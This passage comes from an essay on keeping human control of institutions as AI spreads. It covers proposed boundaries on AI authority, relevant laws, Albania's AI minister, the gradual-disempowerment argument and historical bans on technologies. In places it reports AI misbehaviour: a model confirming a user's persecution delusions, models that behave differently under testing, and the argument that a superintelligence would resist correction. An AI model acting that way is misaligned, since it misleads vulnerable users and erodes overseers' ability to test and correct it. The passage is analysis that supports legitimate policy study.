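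The cases in this series don't get steadily harder, and no single feature explains how hard each one is. Amodei's distinction separates cars from the budget, and nearly everyone would agree with that. He wrote that there are countless hard cases and that no single decision-maker should settle them all, so he may not want a sharper line, but legislators need one.

### Three boundaries

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose drawing the line by types of authority instead of by tasks. Under their proposal:

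- AI systems would have no authority over irreversible decisions, meaning decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Examples are the use of force, the shutdown of critical infrastructure and binding adjudication.
- They would have no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters, privileged credentials and capital accounts.
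- They could not expand their own permissions, capabilities or connections faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

Shu and Wei prefer boundaries to proofs of correctness because they doubt that anyone can prove an advanced system will always be correct, and because small error rates add up over many actions. If each of $N$ independent actions has a probability $p$ of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a one-in-a-million risk per action and a million actions, that chance is about 63%.

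They measure how much control a person, an institution or an AI system has by multiplying four numbers:

$$E^{c} = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \phi$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many decisions it makes in a period, $\iota$ is their average impact, $\rho$ is how widely each one takes effect, and $\phi$ is the share that take effect and that no one outside can reverse in substance. For example, a judge might pass 300 sentences a year, averaging two years in prison, with no appeals. If each sentence takes effect once, the judge scores 300 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 600. An AI system that recommends 30,000 such sentences scores zero if judges properly review every one. If 5% go through unread, it scores 3,000, five times the judge's score. This number explains how a system that people usually check can come to outweigh the people who check it, though Shu and Wei don't claim that it measures anything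 physical.

They also offer a theorem that if all three boundaries always hold, the decision-maker with the most control remains a human institution. The proof is looser than the statement. The reasoning is that the boundaries cap the AI's control, and that this cap is below the human level because people must still authorise whatever the boundaries cover. But a system could make a huge number of small decisions that no boundary covers, and together these might matter more than the ones people authorise. The third boundary also limits the speed of self-expansion but not the total. A system that added 1% of its original authority each month would double its authority in a little over eight years without ever needing approval.

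The boundaries are still useful for sorting the six tasks.

| Task | Irreversible decisions | Critical resources | Self-expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Allowed, since most manoeuvres carry little expected cost | Allowed for one car; barred if the AI holds the credentials to update a whole fleet | Allowed |
| Designing a drug | Allowed if a regulator decides on approval | Allowed | Allowed |
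| Writing software | Usually allowed; barred for releasing self-propagating code | Barred if the AI holds privileged credentials | Barred if the AI builds its successor without approval |
| Setting interest rates | Unclear | Barred if the AI moves the central bank's money itself | Allowed |
| Sentencing an offender | Barred if the sentence is binding | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allocating a budget | Barred for spending that is costly to undo | Barred if the AI controls the treasury's accounts | Barred if the AI can fund its own growth |

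This handles software better than Amodei's distinction does, because it separates the payroll program from the successor model without an exception. For interest rates, it's unclear whether "large expected cost" applies to the rate rise itself, which a central bank can reverse at its next meeting, or also to the bankruptcies the rise has caused, which it can't.

In other places the boundaries are too strict. When a power grid is failing, automatic equipment may cut off some areas within a fraction of a second to save the rest, which is too fast for anyone to approve. If an AI system could do this better, the first boundary would probably still forbid it. The boundaries can also be too permissive. An AI system could write the national school curriculum each year without using a bank account or expanding its own powers, and parliament could replace the curriculum the year after. All three boundaries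 would allow this, and it would still be delegation as long as parliament could take the job back. But someone who values human control as an end in itself would object that people had stopped deciding what their children learn. The boundaries don't account for that objection because they include no test for value judgements.

Shu and Wei expect organisations to weaken the boundaries through steps that each look reasonable. A company automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. They also warn against treating approval as a formality. A judge who signed every recommended sentence without reading it would respect the first boundary only in form. Their model is theoretical, and they leave later work to determine when human review stops mattering in a court or a bank.

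Anthropic has adopted something close to the third boundary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay Amodei published on 30 November, reports that after training a model more capable than any before it, the company now waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. AFP had noted four days earlier that he hadn't said where the line on self-improvement should be, and a waiting period is at least part of an answer. However, it is weaker than requiring approval, because the model can start work when the time runs out unless somebody acts to stop it.

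### What the law reserves for people

The law already reserves some offices and decisions for humans, though legislators wrote several of these rules without AI in mind. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so an AI system can't sit on the board. The statute doesn't require this of officers, and the manager of a Delaware limited liability company can be another company. Human directors can also approve whatever an AI system proposes. *machine organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an "implicit handoff", in which people at an AI company come to use its model widely in ways that outsiders can't follow. This could happen even if every director of the company were a natural person. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to supervise the company, and this may protect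 human control more than the natural-person requirement does, because it gives directors a reason to read what they are asked to approve.

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and go to court in its own name. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would also deny AI personhood and would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. Such laws make it harder for a firm to blame its software as a separate wrongdoer. They do little to limit delegation, because a system doesn't need personhood to run a warehouse or move its owner's money.

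European law concentrates on decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to escape it by having a clerk approve every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission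 proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk systems include some that courts use, and a recital to the Act states that a human must still make the final decision there. The article does not bind anyone yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

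Because this rule is about human oversight, it should help a judge overrule a recommended sentence, but a government could comply with it in every ministry and still be unable to run any of them without AI. Neither European article deals much with interest rates or the national budget. Those decisions stay with people because constitutions and statutes give them to parliaments, ministers and committees, and the drafters never had to consider members who weren't human.

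### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has claimed to appoint such a member. Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people use the government's online services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. He said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, and that this would make tenders free of corruption. A week later, Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a screen while opposition members protested.

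Diella was not legally an ordinary minister. Albania's constitution reserves the post for people who could be elected to parliament, which rules out software. The presidential decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister called Diella, so he was accountable for it. At the launch, the government did not explain which decisions Diella could make alone or who would check them, and those details determine how much authority it had. If Diella scored bids and officials chose among them, it would be an adviser despite its title. If it awarded contracts itself, it would be committing public money in ways that are expensive to cancel, and would probably cross the first two of Shu and Wei's boundaries.

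In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. That December, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors investigated the state agency that had developed Diella, and its director and her deputy were placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspected rigging involved the agency's own contracts, not any decision by Diella. Rama had argued for an AI minister because software can't take a bribe, but that doesn't prevent bribery of the people who choose its data and criteria.

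## Why control of institutions is said to come before safety policy

Albania's prosecutors could investigate the agency behind Diella because they didn't work for it. If the agency had also supplied software that did the prosecutors' job, its director would have faced much less risk of being investigated.

The precondition argument generalises from cases like this. It holds that people must secure control of their institutions before they can expect any AI safety policy to keep working:

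1. Safety policy is a series of corrections, not a rule that someone writes once.
2. Corrections need institutions that notice harm, decide what to do and enforce the decision.
3. Institutions serve people because people can steer them (through votes, purchases and law) and because institutions need people (as workers, taxpayers and soldiers).
4. AI that replaces people weakens both.
5. Influence over institutions is hard to regain after people have lost it.

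On this argument, control must therefore come first. If all five premises are true, a country could pass an excellent AI law this year and be unable to fix it in 2040. Premises 3 to 5 come mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

### Policy as a series of corrections

People usually find out how an AI system fails after it is in use, so a legislature can't expect to write one rule and leave it alone. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Epic, an American company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether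 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. A law that only required testing before sale would have let this tool through. Someone had to compare the tool's alerts with what happened to real patients before anyone could write a better rule.

Newer AI systems are harder to test. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Governments commissioned this research review, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench a useless rule if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Either way, governments will probably have to revisit the rule later.

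Revising a rule requires a working institution. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. They needed records of what had happened and exchanges that would obey. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as a good example of how to regulate new dangers as they arise, so they seem to accept the first two premises.

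Even a permanent ban on superintelligence, which might seem to be a single rule, would require a series of corrections. It would need inspectors, and somebody would have to keep redefining the forbidden systems as training methods changed.

### Why institutions serve people at all

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, sue, or buy one product instead of another. Institutions also have to treat people tolerably because they can't run without them. For example, a government will hesitate to order soldiers to fire on their neighbours if it expects them to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence "explicit" and influence that comes from being needed "implicit". They think people underestimate implicit influence because no society has ever had to do without it.

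Taxes show how much it can matter. Suppose a state collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over most paid work. The state still collects 100, but now 20 comes from wages and 80 from the profits of firms that run on AI.

| Effect on annual revenue | Wages supply 80 | Wages supply 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers withhold a quarter of wage taxes | −20 | −5 |
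| Firms move a quarter of taxed profits abroad | −5 | −20 |
| A health programme raises wages by 10% | +8 | +2 |

If the health programme costs 6, it pays for itself at first, and even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund it. Later it loses 4, and the same minister would rather spend the money on power stations for data centres. This can happen without anyone in the government becoming hostile to people. Voters can still insist on the programme, but they now have to win an argument for funding it, which they didn't have to do when it paid for itself.

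Pensioners are a difficult case for this premise. They pay little tax on wages and cost the state a great deal, but governments in rich democracies treat them fairly well, largely because they vote. So votes can protect people whom the state doesn't need. However, the officials who run the pension system have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which would not be true of AI systems that replaced them.

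### Do oil states show the same thing?

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Many political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which governments with oil money can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep people content with low taxes and generous spending, and afford larger security forces.

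Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Because countries with and without oil differ in many other lasting ways, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became less so. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the oil money. Thad Dunning had already argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to fear elections.

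I would not put much weight on this analogy in either direction, and neither should a legislator.

Even on Ross's account, oil mostly helps existing autocracies survive. There are few clear cases of it destroying an established democracy, and the usual example, Venezuela, is disputed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, later put most of the proceeds into a savings fund, and still taxes wages heavily. It is an encouraging example of securing control before the money arrives, but it is only one country.

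AI also differs from oil, mostly in ways that make the danger greater. Dunning's mechanism probably doesn't apply to AI, because the profits would largely belong to the rich people whom voters might want to tax. Even an oil monarchy needs human clerks, guards and tank crews. A state that replaced them with AI would escape a constraint on every government in these studies. But if the profits went to foreign companies that a government couldn't tax, the government would be poorer and would still depend on its own taxpayers, much like many oil states before the 1970s.

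### Could aligned AI protect people instead?

An optimist could reply that premise 3 overlooks another reason institutions might serve people, which is that developers might align the AI systems that staff them. A human tax inspector may refuse to ruin a dissident on the government's orders. A well-trained AI inspector might refuse more reliably, since it has no family to threaten. People would then regain much of the protection they lost when AI replaced human inspectors.

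Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Suppose a firm's AI does what the shareholders want and closes a factory. The finance ministry's AI then does what the minister wants and moves the town's health funding to something that raises more revenue. Both systems are aligned with the people they work for, but the town is worse off and has nothing to bargain with.

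A system aligned with everybody's interests is harder to dismiss. If people could be certain that it would always protect them, the argument that control must come before safety policy would fail, and they would need a reason other than safety to keep control. Without that certainty, people still need a way to correct the system when it is slightly wrong about what is good for them.

### How replacement spreads

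In the economy, replacement can begin when a firm buys an AI system that does its accounts better and more cheaply than its accountants. Rivals that keep their accountants lose business, so even managers who dislike the change have to follow. As wages become a smaller share of income, firms have less reason to make what workers want to buy and more reason to make what other firms and their AI systems need. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but command a shrinking share of a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic necessities. The first could turn into the second if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy.

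The state stops needing people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. AI surveillance makes protests easier to prevent, and AI systems may draft laws too complex for members of parliament to follow without AI help. Elections can continue, but the winners are less and less able to change what the state does.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because ideas have needed people to pass them on. An idea that ruins its believers therefore usually has trouble spreading. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. AI systems can remove this limit by producing and spreading stories, arguments and fashions without human help. They can also tailor material to whatever holds a person's attention, whether or not it is good for that person.

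Losing control in one area makes losing it in the others more likely. In the tax example, firms that threaten to move a quarter of their profits abroad could cost the state 5 at first and 20 later. The larger threat gives them more influence over the next law on automation, which may let them replace workers faster and reduce wage tax revenue again. They can also pay for AI-written news that makes these changes look normal, and voters who have grown attached to AI companions may oppose limits on them.

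Institutions often make up for one another's failures. A parliament can break up a monopoly, and newspapers can expose a corrupt parliament. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will no longer be able to do this if the same cause weakens all of them at once. That is plausible, but it depends on how several trends would interact, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

### Is AI a normal technology?

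Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people in this way. They accept the human-control premise, calling AI a tool that we "can and should remain in control of", but think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that adopting AI takes longer than improving it. An AI method can improve quickly, but someone still has to turn it into a product, and people then have to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that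 it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect slow adoption to continue, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

These figures are now more than two years old. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that the number of users is a poor guide to how much they use AI, so this doesn't refute them. But slow adoption is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden takeover, because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any sudden change.

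Another of their examples even supports the precondition argument. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics instead of modern AI. They take this as evidence that AI spreads slowly in sensitive areas. But they also say these applications have proliferated, so institutions can automate important judgements about people without waiting for advanced AI.

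The more important disagreement is about what people will do once AI automates their current work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated work to become cheap and people to move to work that AI can't yet do, including more and more work controlling AI. If they are right, firms will still need employees, the state will still collect wage taxes, and premise 4 will be false or at least much weaker. But if AI can also supervise AI more cheaply than people can, premise 4 looks much stronger.

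Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Some ways of protecting institutional control fit that preference. For example, a ministry that keeps engineers who can plan roads by hand pays some extra salaries, but those engineers are also useful in an ordinary software failure.

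### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of disempowerment in real use, *Who's in Charge?* by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (January 2026), concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The grades measured whether a conversation could lead someone to form distorted beliefs, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or hand over personal decisions and actions. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is not very demanding on a four-level scale.

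The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In a typical severe case, Claude kept confirming a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

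As well as the potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over that year, possibly because the kind of person who leaves ratings changed, and the study can't rule this out. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average, which is consistent with Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance but doesn't establish it. Ratings were well below average when the conversation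 showed that someone had acted against their own values, often with regret.

None of this shows that people have lost influence over an institution. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters can still vote, strike and serve on a jury as effectively as before. Workers with accurate beliefs can lose all their bargaining power if their employer replaces them. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of what they measured.

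They do suggest a possible link. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If those teams' work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture could come to do the same. The study doesn't test this, and consumer chats couldn't settle it. Researchers would need to look inside ministries and companies, for example by running withdrawal tests on their AI systems.

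### Whether people could get control back

People have won influence from governments that gave them almost none. In August 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard made Poland's communist government accept an independent trade union, although they had no meaningful vote. The government suppressed the union the following year, but had to negotiate with it again before the partly free elections of 1989. Throughout, the government depended on the strikers' work. If AI had run its shipyards, it would have had much less reason to negotiate. This is probably the best argument for premise 5, because people usually recover influence through a government's dependence on their work, which AI would remove.

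Lost skills are another obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% after three months of using AI support. A hospital can retrain its doctors while some of them still remember how to do the work. If a whole profession forgot, recovery would take much longer.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would resist long before they became powerless. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse, and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they think a technology will do to them, so the expectation of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

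Resistance of this kind already happens. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and the contract they ratified the next year limits automation. But they could close the ports because the ports couldn't run without them. Jedlička therefore gives a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to think people could reverse it late in the process. The conflict he predicts could also do plenty of damage.

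The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it is, with some calling such scenarios implausible and others taking human extinction seriously.

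But that assessment covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour. A footnote distinguishes this from passive loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The precondition argument is mostly about passive loss. Bengio and colleagues discuss related risks in a section on human autonomy, where they call it "highly speculative" that harms to individuals could accumulate into wider social effects.

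Later assessments have the same gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also judged that current AI systems aren't capable enough to cause loss of control, but added that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, and advised policymakers to treat that finding as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control without AI gaining it, so a low estimate of what AI systems could seize doesn't show that institutions are safe.

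### Whether control has to come first

Even if all five premises are true, it doesn't follow that people in control are safe. Yampolskiy illustrated this in *On Controllability of AI* with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally would stop in the middle of a motorway. A government that carried out every order instantly could be just as dangerous if its leader was mistaken or if a few people had seized power.

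This is consistent with the precondition argument, which claims only that control is necessary for lasting safety. But it is a reason not to secure control by making every AI system obey whoever is in charge. People also need to be able to correct the humans who run an institution, so courts and auditors matter as much as the ability to shut down an AI system.

"First" makes more sense as a priority when control of institutions conflicts with safety than as a reason to delay all other safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It would have been reckless to delay those safeguards until governments had secured their tax base. The priority would matter if, for example, a regulator could prevent a fifth of AI accidents this year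 by replacing its inspectors with a system that nobody else could check. Someone who accepts the precondition argument would keep the inspectors and would have to accept the extra accidents.

People can use partial control of institutions to get more. In 1832, a British Parliament that only a small minority of men had been able to vote for passed the Reform Act, which extended the vote to more men. This answers the objection that the argument is circular. The objection is that people secure control partly through laws, such as audit requirements and limits on automation, but need some control to pass those laws, so neither could begin if policy had to wait for control.

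Another charge of circularity is that the argument counts losing control as a harm and then concludes that safety requires control. That reasoning would be circular, but the argument also works if safety means only that AI doesn't kill, injure or impoverish people. Somebody has to correct the mistakes that would lead to those harms, and premises 3 to 5 give reasons to think that institutions might stop doing so. On this definition, the argument depends on facts about labour, taxes and political power that could turn out either way. It also assumes that people still have enough control to protect what remains of it.

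## Whether a society can choose its technologies

Some people think that nobody has ever controlled the direction of technology, so people have no final say over it to keep. If they are right, the human-control premise is impossible to satisfy for superintelligence. It could still apply to governments and corporations, although perhaps not for long once superintelligence existed.

A society chooses its technologies if its decisions to build, delay or refuse them make a lasting difference. Those decisions don't have to hold everywhere or forever. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by thirty years would give people that time to prepare, even if somebody built it afterwards.

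### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
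2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to digital intelligence, or to people augmented by it. He thinks of AI as humanity's offspring and doesn't mind this transfer of power.

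Nobody speaks for humanity, but countries can agree not to build something without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1972, when they signed a treaty restricting missile defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later.

Researchers will probably work out how intelligence works, but that could happen in 2030 or in 2130. A society that can move the date by decades has a real choice about the technology.

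Sutton's argument rests mainly on the claim that researchers won't stop at human-level AI. That is a prediction about what people will decide, so he can't use it to show that they have no decision to make. He needs a reason why they couldn't stop even if most of them wanted to. The obvious one is that anyone who stops will lose to somebody who doesn't. In that case, their ability to stop depends on whether rivals can make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

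Among people, intelligence is only weakly correlated with power, and few heads of government are the most intelligent person in their country. Comparing species supports Sutton more, since gorillas now survive only where people let them. If AI exceeded people by a similar margin, his claim about power would be fairly plausible. But that is a reason not to build such a system, and it doesn't show that people can't refuse to build it.

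Even if each of the four steps independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%, which is high enough to worry about but doesn't make the outcome inevitable.

Sutton also told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons and not much over their own states, so they have little control to lose. He is right about most individuals, but a society can stop a technology even if hardly anyone in it could do so alone. Very few Americans had any say over the supersonic airliner that Boeing was designing with public money, but Congress cut the funding in 1971 and Boeing never built it.

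### Strong and weak determinism

Sutton's position is a version of technological determinism. In its strong form, this is the view that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order whatever people want, and that societies then reorganise around them. In a weaker form, people do choose, but those who turn down a useful technology lose out to competitors who adopt it, so useful technologies spread in the long run.

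The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended something like the weaker version in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss other people's claims, and argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see inventors, officials and customers making choices that could have gone otherwise, while someone who compares continents over a thousand years will see far fewer such choices. Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called "military-economic adaptationism", in which economic and military competition pushes societies onto similar paths by weakening or eliminating those that don't adapt.

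Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms from the seventeenth century, and the country's gunmaking fell far behind Europe's. They could safely keep the restrictions for more than two centuries while Japan was at peace and had few dealings with foreign powers. In 1853 American officers arrived with warships and demanded access to Japanese ports, and within twenty years Japan was building a modern army.

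The strong version has defenders in the AI industry. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by the founders of Mechanize, compares humanity to a stream that follows the easiest path into a valley. Mechanize builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate work. The paper points out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that civilisations with no contact converged on similar technologies. It concludes that full automation of the economy is inevitable, and that people can only decide whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to do it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it false.

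Their evidence better supports the claim that somebody will discover a technology than the claim that everybody will use it. The peoples of the Americas developed farming and cities independently of Eurasia, but in some cases thousands of years later. The Incas ran an empire without writing as Europeans knew it, and toymakers in pre-Columbian Mexico used wheels although nobody there built carts. Modern countries also decline technologies that work. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy has had to import energy as a result, but it has remained independent.

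A society can probably refuse a technology if it would lose little by refusing or if its rivals refuse too. AI seems unlikely to meet the first condition, because a country that gave it up alone could lose a great deal.

### Three technologies that people held back

**Human reproductive cloning.** In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. Much of this restraint came from low demand. Infertile couples had other treatments, and no army or company stood to gain much. The method's failure rate was also alarming. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two live births from 79 embryos. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the related taboo on editing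 the genes of babies that same year, more or less on his own initiative. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed.

AI has almost none of these features. Hundreds of millions of people already use it, investors expect enormous profits, and armies want it. The one similarity is that superintelligence might be as dangerous to its maker as early cloning would have been to a child, but the danger of superintelligence is much harder to demonstrate in advance.

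**Biological weapons** are a harder test because they did have military value. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and a cheap way to kill millions would mostly have helped weaker countries. Most states then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons.

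The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme had tens of thousands of staff, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The convention had no inspectors, so the other parties had relied on defectors and guesswork for most of two decades.

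This is the most worrying precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because a government that expected a decisive advantage would have a stronger motive to cheat than the Soviet Union did. But AI is easier to inspect in one way, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are clearly visible in satellite photographs, whereas a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines. Inspectors would still need access to the chips or their records, since satellite photographs can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous model or to serve videos.

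Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

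A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits as the science improved. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to switch. They could also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

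AI also has few suppliers. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells, and few firms can afford to train the largest models. But a forbidden training run leaves no trace in the air, and it's not obvious what could substitute for superintelligence.

### Aguirre's substitute

Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that society should prevent the development of superintelligence and build controllable tools instead. He thought the danger came from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wanted developers to build only systems that are strong in at most two of these. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent, but only in one narrow field, and it does nothing on its own. A self-driving car acts on its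 own but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a contract.

Aguirre would enforce this mainly by regulating computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and the law would forbid training a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations or running one at more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster running constantly at the second limit would take almost four months to reach the first. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove negligence.

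Aguirre agrees with Sutton that superintelligence would accumulate power. His later paper *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that it would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever builds it. He compares the owner to a chief executive who operates much more slowly than the company. If the company runs fifty times as fast, an executive who takes a week's holiday misses almost a year of its business. Subordinates can't wait for instructions, so they make more and more of the decisions, and an executive who insists on approving everything loses to rivals who don't. A system pursuing almost any goal would also have reason to keep its resources and avoid correction.

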